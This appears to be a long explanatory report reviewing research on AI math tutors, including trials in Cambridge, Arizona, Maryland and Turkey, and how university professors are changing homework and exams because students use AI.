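The percentages correspond to 3 of 52 students, 10 of 52 and 16 of 50, which add up to the 154 questionnaires. The gap between the teacher and the AI tutor is therefore seven students. If both kinds of help were equally stressful, a gap at least this wide would appear by chance about 7 percent of the time. The true difference could plausibly be anywhere from almost nothing to about 27 percentage points.

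The gap between the AI tutor and web search could also easily be chance, but the gap between the teacher and web search is much harder to explain that way. The best-supported conclusion is therefore that a teacher makes hard problems less stressful than working alone with a search engine does. The AI tutor probably falls in between.

Ennion told 张's readers that a teacher might have this effect because teachers are better at noticing when a student is confused or frustrated, and adjust their guidance. The LearnLM trial provides some independent support for this, since its human supervisors often stepped in when the AI's questions went on too long.

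Future software may get better at this. Adelaide University's *Could AI help students feel better about learning maths* describes research led by Florence Gabriel on systems that would look for signs of anxiety or disengagement in a student's input and adapt before the feeling gets worse. The researchers suggest this could work if designers give the system suitable data and goals. But a student who types "ok" might be satisfied or close to giving up, and a teacher who can ask a follow-up question or hear a sigh has more evidence of which it is.

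A tutor can reduce students' stress without teaching them better, for example by doing all the work for them. That is unlikely to explain these results, because the teacher was supposed to give only hints, but it is a reason to measure stress and learning together.

### Would a newer model do better?

Zazoom's *Tutor AI o insegnante in carne e ossa?* (2026), which summarizes an article from the Italian news site Quotidiano.net, identifies the AI tutor as Khanmigo Lite, running on GPT-4. GPT-4 had trouble even with the Turkish high school problems, and Ennion's questions were meant to be beyond A level. Unless the chatbot had prepared solutions to work from, some of its hints were probably wrong or did not lead to a solution.

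Current models would rarely fail on questions like these. A tutor that can solve the problem can also tell whether a student's unusual approach will work, which matters more on hard problems than on routine ones. So if Ennion repeated the experiment today, the teacher's lead in problems solved would probably shrink and might disappear.

The effect on stress is harder to predict, because recognizing frustration isn't a mathematical skill. But following a bad hint for ten minutes is frustrating, so more accurate hints might reduce stress even if the model still couldn't recognize when students were frustrated. Ennion recorded the students' conversations with both the teacher and the chatbot, so researchers could check whether the ten stressed students in the AI group had received worse hints than the others.

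### Why the two English trials point in different directions

In Stanford SCALE's *When Does AI Help Most With Tutoring?*, Chris Agnew, who directs Stanford's AI Hub for Education, says that people hear "AI tutor" and picture a young person talking directly to a chatbot, but that such tutors lie on a spectrum between AI and human. Ennion's students were close to that picture, while human tutors checked everything LearnLM wrote.

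LearnLM also had an easier task, because its prompt included an explanation of the misconception behind each wrong answer. A sixth-former stuck on n² + 7 may have no misconception and may simply not have thought of rewriting the expression. The tutor then has to work out from a few attempts which idea is missing, something a good teacher has practised for years.

The human tutors also behaved differently. The teacher in Ennion's study, like the chatbot, gave hints without answers. Eedi suspects that LearnLM's main advantage was making students think for themselves. If so, Ennion's chatbot had no such advantage over the teacher.

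Ennion also used a different measure from the LearnLM trial. She counted problems that students solved with help, while the trial's best evidence comes from a question students answered before getting any new help. A teacher who guided students efficiently through eight hard problems could do better on Ennion's measure and still do worse on the trial's.

Age probably matters less than any of this. Students of 16 to 18 may be better than 13-year-olds at explaining to a chatbot where they are stuck, which should have favored the AI in Ennion's experiment. But the difficulty of the questions put the AI at a disadvantage, especially with GPT-4.

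The two results are therefore compatible. An AI with prepared explanations and a human checking its messages may help younger students with common mistakes about as well as a tutor does, while an older model working alone is less useful than a teacher on unfamiliar problems. The studies differed in so many ways that nobody can tell how much each difference contributed. Repeating Ennion's experiment with a current model and adding a test without help a week later would remove two of the main uncertainties at modest cost.

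### AI tutors for disadvantaged students

Cambridge University Press & Assessment, the university's publishing and exams organization, announced on December 1 that its study had found teaching mathematics with AI to be fast and largely accurate, but less effective than one-to-one human tuition. This appears to be separate from Ennion's study, which came from the Faculty of Education. The finding is unsurprising, since models sometimes solve a problem correctly and then explain it poorly.

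The finding is awkward for the UK government, which plans to introduce AI tutors for disadvantaged students. Tes' *AI tutors ‘less effective’ than humans for teaching maths* (2026) reports that an AI tool struggled to give high-quality feedback in a study, and that researchers warned the evidence base for AI tutors is "lacking."

The case for such a plan is that families with money can hire a tutor, but schools can't provide one for every child who needs help. Groot, who helped lead the LearnLM research, told KION, a California broadcaster, that Eedi's human tutors "just cannot have conversations with thousands of students at once." Ennion thinks AI tutors should never replace teachers, but sees a use for them when students are working alone and can't get one-to-one help.

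On this argument, a student whose family can't afford a tutor needs to know whether an AI tutor is better than what they have now, which may be a search engine or a general chatbot, so it doesn't much matter that a teacher beats the AI. Ennion's web search group is the closer comparison for that student, and in that comparison the stress results are only tentatively better for the AI.

The larger difficulty is that the existing trials give little reason to expect AI tutors to help the students the government has in mind. Ennion's students were of sixth-form age and willing to attempt questions beyond their course. In Sierra Leone, Gemini helped the stronger students more, and the Tennessee students who stopped using Khanmigo were all behind in mathematics. An AI tutor that mainly helps confident students could widen the gap the government wants to close.

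Cost also complicates the plan, because supervised tutoring like LearnLM's saves little money. A national program could let the AI work alone to save more, but it couldn't then rely on the LearnLM trial's result, because that AI was supervised. The government could start with supervised tutoring and relax the checks only where students keep using the tutor and do better on tests they take without it. The J-PAL trial planned for this school year should help show whether students are likely to do both.

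## Arizona: an AI practice website in middle schools

In the 2025–26 school year, Deer Valley, a suburban district north of Phoenix, introduced 6,000 middle school students to Goblins, a mathematics practice website with an AI tutor. Jing Liu of the University of Maryland found that students who solved at least two problems a week scored 0.11 standard deviations higher on a year-end standardized test than similar students who used Goblins less or not at all. *Same researcher, opposite results* (Barshay, 2026) reports this study together with Liu's randomized experiment at his university, where an AI assistant lowered students' grades.

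The Arizona study did not randomly assign students to use Goblins more heavily, so the heavier users' higher scores may have more to do with the students than with the website. The study's figures on how many students used Goblins are more certain, and they matter because low use has been a persistent problem for learning software.

### How Goblins works

Teachers assign problems from their usual curriculum or upload their own. Students write on a virtual whiteboard, type or speak, and a cartoon avatar of their teacher can reply aloud. The tutor speaks and understands Spanish and six other languages.

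In *What Makes Goblins' Pedagogy So Effective?*, the company's chief executive, Sawyer Altman, says the tutor never gives students the answer. In one of his examples, a student works out 3(6 × 5 − 17), which is 3 × 13, or 39. If the student multiplied only the 30 by 3 and wrote 90 − 17 = 73, the tutor might circle that line and ask what the 3 multiplies. If the student kept replying "IDK," it would offer a similar problem with more guidance, or an animated lesson on brackets.

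The tutor monitors the work on the whiteboard and uses it to determine when to help, so a student doesn't have to ask. For most of the two years of the Tennessee trial, by contrast, students had to click an icon to open Khanmigo.

Deer Valley encouraged teachers to use Goblins with struggling students, but some teachers assigned it to whole classes and others skipped it. According to Goblins' own account of the district, teachers replaced independent practice on paper with the website, which also showed them in real time who was stuck. One teacher, Renee Schuch, used this information to decide which seventh graders to help in person. Any benefit from Goblins may therefore come partly from extra help by teachers.

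### Matching students

The nonprofit Accelerate commissioned the study as part of a group of evaluations covering about 21,000 students in fourteen states. Accelerate's *Classroom AI Is Finally Being Put to the Test* (2026) explains that the nonprofit designed the studies to compare students who used a tool with similar students who didn't, and to meet Tier 2 of the federal standards for evidence in education, which doesn't require random assignment. Accelerate promised to publish even disappointing results, and the companies behind the tools agreed to take part before they knew what the data would show.

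At the time, schools had little other evidence. The AI Hub for Education review, which covered research up to October 2025, found no high-quality study of cause and effect among students in U.S. schools, and the Tennessee trials appeared later.

Researchers use matching to try to imitate a randomized trial when students have already chosen how much to use a website. They compare a student who solved two problems a week, for example, with students who solved fewer but seemed similar at the start of the year, usually in test scores and background. Goblins says that Liu's team compared users with similar classmates who had the same teachers. This keeps the website from looking effective just because good teachers like it.

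It doesn't deal with motivation, and may even make motivation more important. When a teacher assigns everyone the same problems, the students who finish fewer than two a week probably also do less of their other work.

Suppose 200 students have the same teacher and the same fall score, and Goblins has no effect on anyone. Half are diligent and average 62 on the spring test because they finish their homework and study. The other half average 58. Diligent students are also more likely to do the problems on Goblins, as the table shows.

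| | Diligent students | Other students | Average spring score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two or more problems a week | 70 | 30 | 60.8 |
| Fewer or none | 30 | 70 | 59.2 |

The first group scores 1.6 points higher. If the standard deviation is 15, that is an effect size of 0.11, the same as in Arizona, even though the website taught nobody anything. Matching students on fall scores doesn't remove this difference, because they all had the same fall score.

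The comparison could also understate the benefit if teachers gave Goblins to students whose difficulties didn't show up in their earlier scores. Without Goblins, those students might have done worse than their matches. But motivation seems the greater worry, since researchers have seen the same pattern with older software.

### How big is the gain?

A gain of 0.11 standard deviations would move a student from the middle of the comparison group to about the 54th percentile. Accelerate equates this gain to about three additional months of learning. That sounds like more, but both descriptions can be fair, because Accelerate's conversion implies that a typical middle schooler gains only about a third of a standard deviation in a nine-month school year.

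Altman gives a much higher figure for the same two problems a week, 0.24 "standard deviations of growth." He may be dividing by the spread in how much students improved instead of the spread in their scores. The spread in improvement is usually smaller, so the same gain would look larger. The 0.11 figure is better for comparing Goblins with other programs, since most studies divide by the spread in scores.

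The company also reports that students who solved ten problems a week gained more than six extra months. If Goblins works, students who practice more should gain more. But the most diligent students would also solve the most problems, and they might have gained more than their classmates without Goblins.

The gain also looks large for the time students spent, which is another reason to be careful. Altman says two problems take about five minutes. Some students did far more than that, so suppose the heavier users averaged ten minutes a week more than their matches for 30 weeks, or five hours in all. A gain of 0.11 would then be about 0.022 standard deviations per hour. The Tennessee trial, which did use random assignment, implies about 0.007 per hour of practice on Khan Academy, so Goblins would have to be about three times as effective per hour. Well-chosen problems with immediate help could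 explain that difference, but so could the heavier users being more motivated than their matches.

Goblins says that in a second study, at a charter high school in New York, the outside evaluator Leanlab Education found an effect of 0.20 over eight weeks. In the lowest-scoring third of the class, students who used Goblins gained 5 points between January and the June state exam, while those who didn't use it lost 3. This study doesn't resolve the question because, again, students who kept practicing before an exam may have differed from those who didn't.

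### What a randomized trial would settle

Accelerate hopes to commission a randomized trial of Goblins. The researchers would compare all students in the classes that received Goblins, including those who never opened the website, with all students in the other classes. This would rule out motivation as an explanation.

That comparison would probably give a smaller number. If Goblins raises scores by 0.11 for students who solve two problems a week, and half the students in the classes do, the average gain across all the classes would be only about 0.055. Detecting a gain that small would take thousands of students, so a small trial that found no gain would be weak evidence that Goblins doesn't work.

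The trial would show whether giving classes Goblins raises scores, but not whether the AI tutor is responsible. Students might learn just as much from the same problems with a simple right-or-wrong message. Testing this would require a third group that uses the website without the tutor.

*Making AI Tutoring Productive* made this kind of comparison with the NUMI program in Tennessee. The most encouraging results on a later test came when the program built AI help into the steps students had to complete to master a topic. Even those gains were only marginally significant and mostly on material students had already practiced.

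### The five-percent problem

Laurence Holt described the problem of low use in *The 5 Percent Problem* (Education Next, 2024). He noted that companies kept reporting impressive results for students who used their mathematics programs "as recommended," with effect sizes of 0.26 for Khan Academy, 0.22 for i-Ready, 0.20 for DreamBox and 0.14 for IXL. Yet American mathematics scores weren't rising. In the Khan Academy study of 99 districts, only 4.7 percent of students had used the program for the recommended 30 minutes a week.

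Holt compares this to a drug trial in which 95 of 100 patients don't take the medicine as prescribed. The comparison is apt, but it leaves out another possibility he raises, that the 5 percent of students who do practice as recommended would have done just as well with pencil and paper.

Low use isn't always the student's fault. Stacy Marple, a researcher quoted by Holt, watched a seventh grader click on each answer in turn because the student didn't understand an instruction to "isolate the variable." The program couldn't explain "isolate." A tutor that can answer questions, in Spanish if necessary, should at least remove that obstacle.

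In Deer Valley, half of the students reached two problems a week, or more than 50 over the year. Goblins puts the figure at 55 percent and advertises it as about twelve times Khan Academy's 4.7 percent. But the Goblins threshold amounts to roughly five minutes a week, while Khan Academy's is thirty. Only 6 percent of Deer Valley's students used Goblins for at least thirty minutes a week, barely more than Khan Academy's share.

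Half an hour may not be the right standard, though, because a district's average also depends on how many students benefit. If Khan Academy's 0.26 were a true effect on 4.7 percent of students, it would raise the average by 0.012. An effect of 0.11 on half of the students would raise it by 0.055. So if Goblins caused the gain, a modest benefit from a few assigned problems could raise a district's average more than a large benefit that few students get.

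Liu suspects that students used Goblins because they could talk to a likeness of their own teacher. Barshay notes that Goblins seemed to reach English learners and students with disabilities, whom software often fails to engage. She also suggests a less novel reason, that teachers assigned the work. Long before chatbots, a platform called ASSISTments produced strong results from small amounts of teacher-assigned practice with instant feedback.

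The usage figures can't distinguish between these explanations because they measure the number of problems solved, not conversations. A student who solved two problems a week may have talked to the avatar at length or hardly at all.

### How students used Khanmigo

*One Click Away* used data from the second year of the Tennessee trial to match 563 students' messages to Khanmigo with their work on Khan Academy. Although 96 percent of them tried Khanmigo, the typical student messaged it on only a third of the days they practiced. A tutor should be most useful after a wrong answer, but only 17 percent of the sessions with one included a message to Khanmigo.

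Most messages contained little mathematics. About 39 percent were bare answers to Khanmigo's questions, 24 percent were clicks on suggested prompts, and 13 percent were replies such as "idk" or requests for the answer. Another 9 percent were off-task, including a request for an essay on the history of pizza. Only 14.5 percent contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning. The bare answers aren't necessarily a bad sign, since a student asked for the length of a rectangle can reasonably reply "10."

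These students did practice, averaging about 30 minutes a week on Khan Academy, because their schools had set aside time for it, but the scheduled time didn't lead them to ask for help.

On January 29, 2026, Khan Academy began opening the Khanmigo tutor automatically soon after a page loaded, but the researchers found no detectable change in how often students messaged it. After the trial, Khanmigo was redesigned to offer help when a student makes a mistake. This may work better because the student has a reason to respond.

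Sal Khan says in the Miami Herald's *Khan Academy's founder says AI tutoring revolution hasn't come for education, yet* that Khanmigo was "a non-event" for many students. He compares it to sitting at the back of a classroom and waiting for students to come over. But he rejects the conclusion that AI tutoring failed. In *Khanmigo's First Chapter Changed How I Think About AI*, he says he meant only that the first version changed learning less than he had hoped.

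Khan also takes an optimistic view of the trial's scores. Being in a grade that used Khan Academy with Khanmigo raised scores by about 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations a year. In *What I found compelling in a new randomized trial of Khan Academy*, he prefers 0.14, the estimated effect of a full year of active participation. Adjusting for students who had left the remedial program makes sense, but 0.14 comes from the better of the two years. The same calculation for both years gives about 0.09, and neither estimate separates the effect of the AI from that of the rest of Khan Academy.

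Other AI tutors have the same problem. *Access is Not Enough* describes two randomized trials of an AI reading tutor in elementary schools. Among children given the tutor without a person to encourage them, nearly half never opened it, even though their schools had set aside time for it. The rest averaged two to five minutes a week. Susanna Loeb, who runs a Stanford center for research on tutoring, called low take-up researchers' "biggest finding" in LA School Report's *AI Tutors Not Yet a Replacement for Humans, Research Says*.

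### Would the money be better spent on people?

Dan Meyer, a former mathematics teacher, thinks schools should look first at what already works. In *Why AI Hasn't Transformed Math Instruction (and Probably Won't)*, an Education Week interview, Hess (2026) asked him about a survey in which only 3 percent of teachers said they used AI "a lot." Meyer replied that the figure had hardly moved from 2 percent a year earlier. He guesses that more than 90 percent of teachers would say they use their digital projector a lot, which helps them share students' ideas with the class.

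Meyer is a vice president at Amplify, which sells curriculum materials, and he acknowledges a conflict of interest, but his argument about evidence doesn't depend on his job. He says studies often give the AI group something extra, such as more time or tutoring, and that the benefits shrink when researchers control for this. A similar objection applies to the Arizona result, because the students who used the website more may also have been more motivated.

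Meyer says the human tutoring programs that work have students meet a trusted adult in person several times a week and do work that follows their curriculum. Goblins also follows the curriculum, but Meyer doubts that a chatbot can form the kind of relationship most children need to learn. He also worries that students in separate conversations with chatbots will lose the chance to learn from one another. That is less of a problem when Goblins replaces a worksheet than when it replaces a class discussion.

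The evidence supports Meyer on how much tutoring helps. According to *One Click Away*, intensive in-person tutoring raises scores by about 0.2 to 0.4 standard deviations a year. The usual reply is that few districts can provide it to every student who needs it. It often costs several thousand dollars per student per year, and districts that try to expand it struggle to find staff and maintain quality.

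| | Added cost per student per year | Annual gain (standard deviations) | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intensive in-person tutoring | Several thousand dollars | 0.2 to 0.4 | Randomized trials |
| Khan Academy with Khanmigo | About $15 | 0.06 to 0.08 | One randomized trial |
| Goblins, at least two problems a week | Varies by plan | 0.11 | Matched comparison |

The $15 covers only the license, because Tennessee schools were already paying adults to supervise small remedial groups. A district without those classes would have to pay for staff too, or risk the low use that Holt describes. Goblins could cost very little at the level of use in Liu's study, which was two problems a week, or about nine a month. Goblins' *Best AI math tutor for schools (2026)* says the free plan includes live help on 15 problems per student each month.

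A district could spend $3,000 to tutor one student or to buy 200 Khan Academy licenses. The licenses would produce more learning in total if the schools already had supervised time for practice. But a student who is two years behind can use only one license, so buying more wouldn't increase that student's gain. Philip Oreopoulos and Nina Low, who ran the Tennessee trial, don't present the software as a substitute for tutors.

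Schools can also combine AI and human tutoring. *Improving Student Learning with Hybrid Human-AI Tutoring* (2023) describes a program that costs about $700 per student per year. But the human tutors have to do more than encourage students. In the reading trials, adding an adult to keep children engaged increased their use of the AI tutor but didn't raise their scores. A district that can afford only a few mathematics tutors might do better to have them teach the students who still aren't practicing after a month.

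## Maryland: an AI assistant in university courses

The University of Maryland built an AI assistant for its courses and had Jing Liu test it before offering it to all 40,000 students. In the fall of 2025, Liu's team randomly chose 15 of 30 professors to add the assistant to their classes. *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*, by Liu, Sweet and colleagues, reports that final grades in those classes were 0.37 standard deviations lower than in classes of the same course without the assistant.

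Only about 15 percent of the students with access to the assistant used it, so it is unlikely to have lowered the average by that much. The trial is good evidence that students may ignore an AI tool their university builds for them, but much weaker evidence that the tool did harm.

The 2,379 students took courses in subjects including mathematics, English, biology and social science. The main results combine all these subjects, so they aren't findings about mathematics alone.

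### What the assistant could do

The Virtual Study Assistant ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o inside the website where Maryland's professors post their course materials. When a student asked a question, the software searched the slides, readings and video transcripts that the professor had selected, and the model based its answer mainly on the results. A student who missed a definition in a lecture could ask for it at midnight and get the professor's version.

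Professors could choose between the default mode, which gave students the answer immediately, and tutor mode, which guided them toward it. Only two professors had tutor mode on at the end of the term, according to a passage of the paper quoted in *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?* (Bartanen, 2026). Most students with the assistant therefore had something close to a general chatbot, with access to their course materials and no guardrails.

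Suppose a calculus student believes that the derivative of a product is the product of the derivatives. The student would then differentiate x² sin x as 2x cos x. An assistant in the default mode would give the correct answer, 2x sin x + x² cos x, but it could identify the student's mistake only if the student also typed in the wrong answer.

Students asked for feedback on their own work in only 0.7 percent, or about 24, of the 3,460 requests categorized in *Students Got an AI Tutor Built for Their Class* (L O L G O P, 2026). They sought information, explanations or solutions in 73.8 percent of requests, and practice or help preparing for a test in 11.3 percent.

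About 40 percent of the students who tried the assistant had only one session with it. Most use was in one or two science or mathematics-related courses, around exam dates. Students with the weakest high school grades were generally more likely to try it than those with better grades, so it reached some of the students who might need help most.

### Lower grades and less activity online

The table shows the estimated effects of having the assistant in a class, whether or not a student used it. All the figures come from comparisons between sections of the same course. The last column shows where a student from the middle of the comparison group would end up if the results followed a bell curve.

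| Outcome | Effect (standard deviations) | New percentile |
|---|---|---|
| Final grade | −0.37 | 36th |
| Views of course web pages | −0.37 | 36th |
| Days active on the course website | −0.51 | 31st |
| Recorded participation online | −0.90 | 18th |

Recorded participation includes discussion posts, quizzes and submitted assignments. An effect of −0.90 is enormous for a tool that most students never opened.

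Some professors had no counterpart teaching the same course, so the researchers compared them with colleagues teaching similar courses. With these professors included, the effect on grades was −0.29 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant by the usual standard. The reported result implies a plausible range from a loss of about 0.6 standard deviations to a very slight gain.

The abstract of the October version of the paper, *The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring on Student Performance and Engagement*, gave only the larger of the two grade effects. The newer version's abstract gives both, and its title refers to "access" to an AI tutor, which is more accurate because so few students received any tutoring.

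Final grades are also a less direct measure of learning than a test without AI. They often combine exams with homework and participation, so a student who knows the material can still lose points for skipping online quizzes. AI could have raised homework scores without improving learning, as it raised practice scores in Turkey, but the estimated effects on homework scores in Maryland were zero or negative.

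### Why 30 professors give an uncertain result

Randomly assigning 2,379 students individually would have given a much more certain result than randomly assigning 30 professors. A professor's students share the same lectures and grading standards, so one harsh grader can lower dozens of grades.

Suppose the professors formed 15 pairs, the two professors in each pair taught the same course, and the assistant had no effect. There would still be about a 6 percent chance that the harsher grader got the assistant in at least 11 pairs, which would make the assistant seem to lower grades.

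The 30 professors had about 79 students each. If differences between professors accounted for a tenth of the variation in grades, the 2,379 students would provide only about as much information as 270 students assigned individually. The margin of error would be roughly 0.24 standard deviations instead of 0.08. Comparing sections of the same course helps, because calculus grades may differ from English grades for reasons unrelated to AI, but it leaves out some of the professors.

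The study assigned professors rather than individual students because, if only half of a class had the assistant, students could share its answers with friends, and the professor couldn't easily build it into the course.

Some of the original participants also seem to be missing from the results. *AI, AI Everywhere, and Not a Chance to Think* (Clark, Engelberg and colleagues, 2026) describes a study with over 40 instructors and 3,000 students. If professors with the assistant were more likely to drop out than those without it, the two groups would no longer be comparable.

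### Lower grades without using the assistant

If the assistant affected only the 15 percent of students who used it, it would have had to lower their grades by about 1.9 standard deviations to bring the overall average down by 0.29. That would take a student from the middle of the class to about the 3rd percentile. An effect that large isn't believable, especially when so many users had only one session.

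The University of Maryland's *Fall 2025 AI Research Study* reports that the findings held even for students who had access to the assistant but never used it. So either the assistant affected whole classes, or the classes differed for some other reason.

Students in both groups could still use ChatGPT or another general chatbot, so the trial tested the effect of adding an official assistant to whatever students already used, rather than comparing learning with AI to learning without it. This would normally make the difference between the groups smaller, because students without the assistant could get similar help elsewhere. But an official assistant might also make AI seem more acceptable, so students who never opened it may have used ChatGPT for more of their coursework. To check this, researchers would need to know how much students in both groups used other chatbots.

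Bartanen, an education professor, doubts that the effects are real. Students used the assistant so little that he would almost certainly have expected no effect, and he thinks readers could reasonably dismiss the findings for that reason. His objection is fair for the finding of lower grades, since a chance difference between a few professors is at least as plausible as harm from a tool that most students ignored.

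Course design could explain much of the drop in online activity. A professor who sets a weekly quiz on the course website will record far more online participation than one who gives quizzes on paper. If more of the professors who relied on the website were in the comparison group, a large gap would appear even among students who had never opened the assistant.

### Losing contact with the course

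Liu and colleagues are concerned that AI may replace activities that help students learn. Even a student who gets only good explanations from AI may learn less overall by spending less time on the rest of the course. This concern differs from the crutch explanation for the Turkish results, in which students let the chatbot solve the problem in front of them.

The calculus student might, for example, get a clear explanation of derivatives at midnight and skip office hours the next day, where the professor could have asked to see some work and found the mistake with products. Professors also lose information when students stop asking them questions, because a professor who hears the same question from ten students knows to explain the point again in class. Maryland's assistant partly made up for this by letting professors see the kinds of questions students were typing.

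The direct evidence for this explanation is a survey in which students who used the assistant were more likely than nonusers in the same classes to report asking their professors fewer questions about course content and sending them fewer messages. But students chose whether to use the assistant, and those who were already reluctant to approach a professor may have been more likely to use it. Sending fewer messages also does not necessarily mean learning less calculus, since some messages are about matters such as deadlines.

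There is less evidence about attendance and effort. Students were active on the course website on fewer days, but a student can attend every lecture without opening it. Some may have viewed fewer pages because the assistant answered their practical questions, but this can't explain much of the drop, since only 7.6 percent of the requests (about 260) were about finding things on the website or other practical matters.

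The estimated loss in grades was more than twice as large for first-generation students, whose parents didn't go to college, as for other students. First-generation students may depend more on contact with professors if nobody at home can help with university work. But Liu and colleagues found limited evidence overall that the effects differed between groups, and the estimate for first-generation students depends on the same small number of professors.

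### When teachers use AI to prepare lessons

Students may also become less engaged when only their teacher uses AI. In *Generative AI Can Harm Teaching*, Sungu, Lira and Duckworth report a randomized trial with 193 teachers and 2,816 students in a chain of private middle and high schools in Turkey. For ten weeks in spring 2025, some teachers had an assistant based on GPT-4o and the national curriculum, while the others taught as usual. Students whose teachers had the assistant found their courses less enjoyable, less interesting and less important, and their motivation was 0.11 standard deviations lower. The data covered about five courses per student, so this result isn't specific to mathematics either. Average exam scores didn't change significantly, but Kirschner notes in *Efficient ≠ Good* that students of lower-performing teachers with the assistant scored 0.129 standard deviations lower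 and were less confident.

Teachers mostly used the assistant to produce materials such as lecture notes and homework, and typically gave it only two prompts per conversation. Alp Sungu, who also worked on the earlier Turkish experiment, suspects that the materials lacked the teachers' personal voice and that weaker teachers were more likely to use them unchanged. But *Teachers save time with AI. Their students may pay the price* (Barshay, 2026) notes that the researchers didn't observe lessons or examine the materials. Teachers in the comparison group could also use other AI tools, so this trial, like Maryland's, measured the effect of adding another assistant.

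### What the university decided

Maryland has not released its assistant to the whole campus. In *Maryland AI Research Raised More Questions Than Answers*, Jennifer King Rice, the university's provost and one of the paper's ten authors, told Palmer (2026) that the study had produced no clear findings and that, before a wider release, the university needed to understand how to support students and professors in using such tools. Several other authors work for the division that built the assistant, so they had little incentive to exaggerate its harm.

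The university still lets some professors use the assistant and advises them to treat it as a structured supplement, not a replacement for solving problems, going to office hours or meeting with classmates.

The decision to wait seems sensible, because the trial found no benefit and few students used the tool. Earlier anecdotal reports had been more encouraging, and Axel Persaud, who oversaw a pilot in a few dozen classes, called them "pretty good" in the University of Maryland's *Participants Sought for Campus Study of AI Classroom Support*. If the university had relied on those reports, it might have given all 40,000 students an assistant that most of them would have ignored.

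A larger trial, covering 7,200 students at 19 universities over three semesters, had a better result. Instructors designed AI tools for their own classes, and *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026) reports that students did better on supervised, in-person exams. Their activity in the course didn't change, so course-based AI doesn't have to reduce engagement. Instructors who build their own tool probably have a clearer idea of how students should use it than professors who receive a finished one and leave it in its default mode.

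A second trial at Maryland could give clearer results if more professors took part, used tutor mode and set specific work with the assistant. If every section of a course also took the same supervised exam, differences in grading would not affect the results. When the university recruited professors for the first trial, the researchers planned to track students' longer-term performance and whether they stayed in their majors. Those results could show whether any harm lasts beyond a single course.

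## University mathematics courses that changed homework, exams and AI rules

The University of Maryland added an AI assistant to courses that otherwise stayed much the same, but some mathematics professors elsewhere have changed their courses because their students already use AI. In November 2026, Truman Dickerson of Business Insider wrote about an introductory class at Caltech whose professor had stopped grading homework. According to the headline in ponder's listing of the article, *I went to a math class at Caltech*, the professor stopped because everyone is using AI.

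Richard Borcherds, a mathematician at the University of California, Berkeley, who won the Fields Medal in 1998, has also stopped grading homework for correctness. His students now get credit for handing it in on time, according to Greenwood (2026), in *Berkley Professor stops grading homework over AI*. Borcherds says that grading for correctness gives students "a huge incentive" to use AI and penalizes honest students. He also knows of no easy way to tell a student's work from a chatbot's, now that obvious AI mistakes are becoming rarer.

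Both professors were responding to the dispute that Arsenault described in The Star as unsettling campuses across the country. In mathematics, the dispute is largely about homework.

### The two purposes of homework

Homework gives students practice and shows the professor what they can do. Suppose a first-year course asks for a proof that in any group of six people, either three all know each other or three are all strangers. One proof begins by picking one person, Maya. She either knows at least three of the other five or is a stranger to at least three. Suppose she knows three of them. If any two of those three know each other, those two and Maya all know each other. If no two do, the three are all strangers. The other case works the same way.

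A student might need a whole evening to think of starting with one person, and spending that time is how the student practices. A correct proof used to be reasonable evidence that the student, or at least a friend, had put in the time. A general chatbot can write the proof in seconds, so the professor learns little from reading it and the student can easily skip the practice.

Grading homework makes skipping the work more tempting. If homework counts for 20 percent of the course, a student who works alone and gets three-quarters of it right earns 15 points, while one who copies perfect answers earns 20. Requiring handwritten work doesn't help much, since students can copy a proof from a screen.

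A committee of MIT students, faculty and staff also says, in a report dated August 13, that AI can produce credible answers to almost any written assignment in MIT's undergraduate curriculum, including proofs (MIT, 2026). The committee thinks this makes problem sets and take-home exams less useful for both teaching and assessment.

*Study finds AI boosted homework scores 18%—then tanked exam results 20%* (Rogelberg, 2026) describes research on 26,811 Chinese students in grades 7 to 12. With AI, homework scores rose by 18 percent and the time students spent fell by 30 percent, but exam results later fell by 20 percent. The research is probably the study by Strömberg and colleagues mentioned in the section on Turkey, so it shouldn't count as a second confirmation.

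It is hard to say how many university students have AI do their homework. Greenwood cites Cornell University research on more than 95,000 students at 20 public research universities in the United States, in which 37 percent said they used generative AI at least monthly and 9 percent said they had used it to cheat. But students may not admit to cheating, or may not consider what they do cheating. Rismanchian and colleagues note that surveys of this kind show little change in how students learn, whereas the ALEKS records of students' work that they studied show a large one.

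### What the remedies measure and cost

The table compares four remedies for a course with 200 students. The hours are rough estimates that assume it takes 15 minutes to mark an exam paper or hold an oral exam, and five minutes to discuss one assignment with a student.

| Remedy | What it measures | Staff time | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Homework credit for completion | Whether students hand in work | Almost none | Weak: in one online experiment, points didn't change how people used AI |
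| Supervised written exam | Unassisted performance against the clock | About 50 hours of marking per exam, plus supervision | Good as a measure; less clear as a way to get students to practice |
| Oral exam | Unassisted understanding of one or two problems | About 50 hours per round | Mostly expert judgment |
| AI allowed, with an explanation in person | Whether students understand what they hand in | About 17 hours per assignment | Indirect and mixed |

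The remedies work better in combination. Credit for completing homework measures almost nothing about how much mathematics a student knows, so a professor who gives it also needs an exam. If grades depend entirely on exams, the professor still needs some way to get students to practice.

### Homework without marks for correctness

In the example above, giving credit for completion removes the five-point reward for copying. It also saves marking time, since grading 200 assignments at ten minutes each takes about 33 hours a week.

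But a student may copy the proof about six people more to free up the evening than to earn points. Completion credit doesn't remove that motive, and may even make copying feel more harmless. Borcherds himself calls it "not a very good system" and says he has no better one for now.

In the fractions experiment by Maier and colleagues, people requested fewer complete answers when they saw feedback on their use of help, but not when they could earn more points by using less. This is a reason to doubt that marks are the main influence. But points in an online experiment matter far less than a university grade, so marks may well have more influence at Berkeley. A professor who stops grading homework could still try feedback, for example by giving a short supervised quiz on the same material each week and showing students their homework and quiz results side by side.

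Students also lose feedback when nobody checks their answers. A student who proves the case where Maya knows three people but forgets the case where she doesn't will get full credit and may never notice the omission. AI can supply some of that feedback, as Imperial College London's system does for first proofs. The MIT committee suggests giving students an AI grader with the assignment so they can check their own work, but not using it to decide final grades.

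### Exams in a supervised room

Borcherds calls online exams a waste of time, according to Cawley (2026) in *Online exams are now a waste of time*. Tom's Hardware's *Fields Medal-winning UC Berkeley professor ends graded homework due to AI cheating* reports that he sees in-person exams as the only solution left.

In the spring of 2026, Roberto Serrano, an economist at Brown University, changed the midterm in his advanced mathematical economics course to a take-home exam. Two of his students had been shot in a mass shooting, and he was concerned about the class's mental health (Gioino, 2026, *Humanity has chosen to become idiots*). In earlier years, the midterm average had ranged from the 60s to the 80s. This time it was 96, and nearly half of the students had a perfect score (Svrluga, 2026, *An Ivy League professor suspected AI cheating*).

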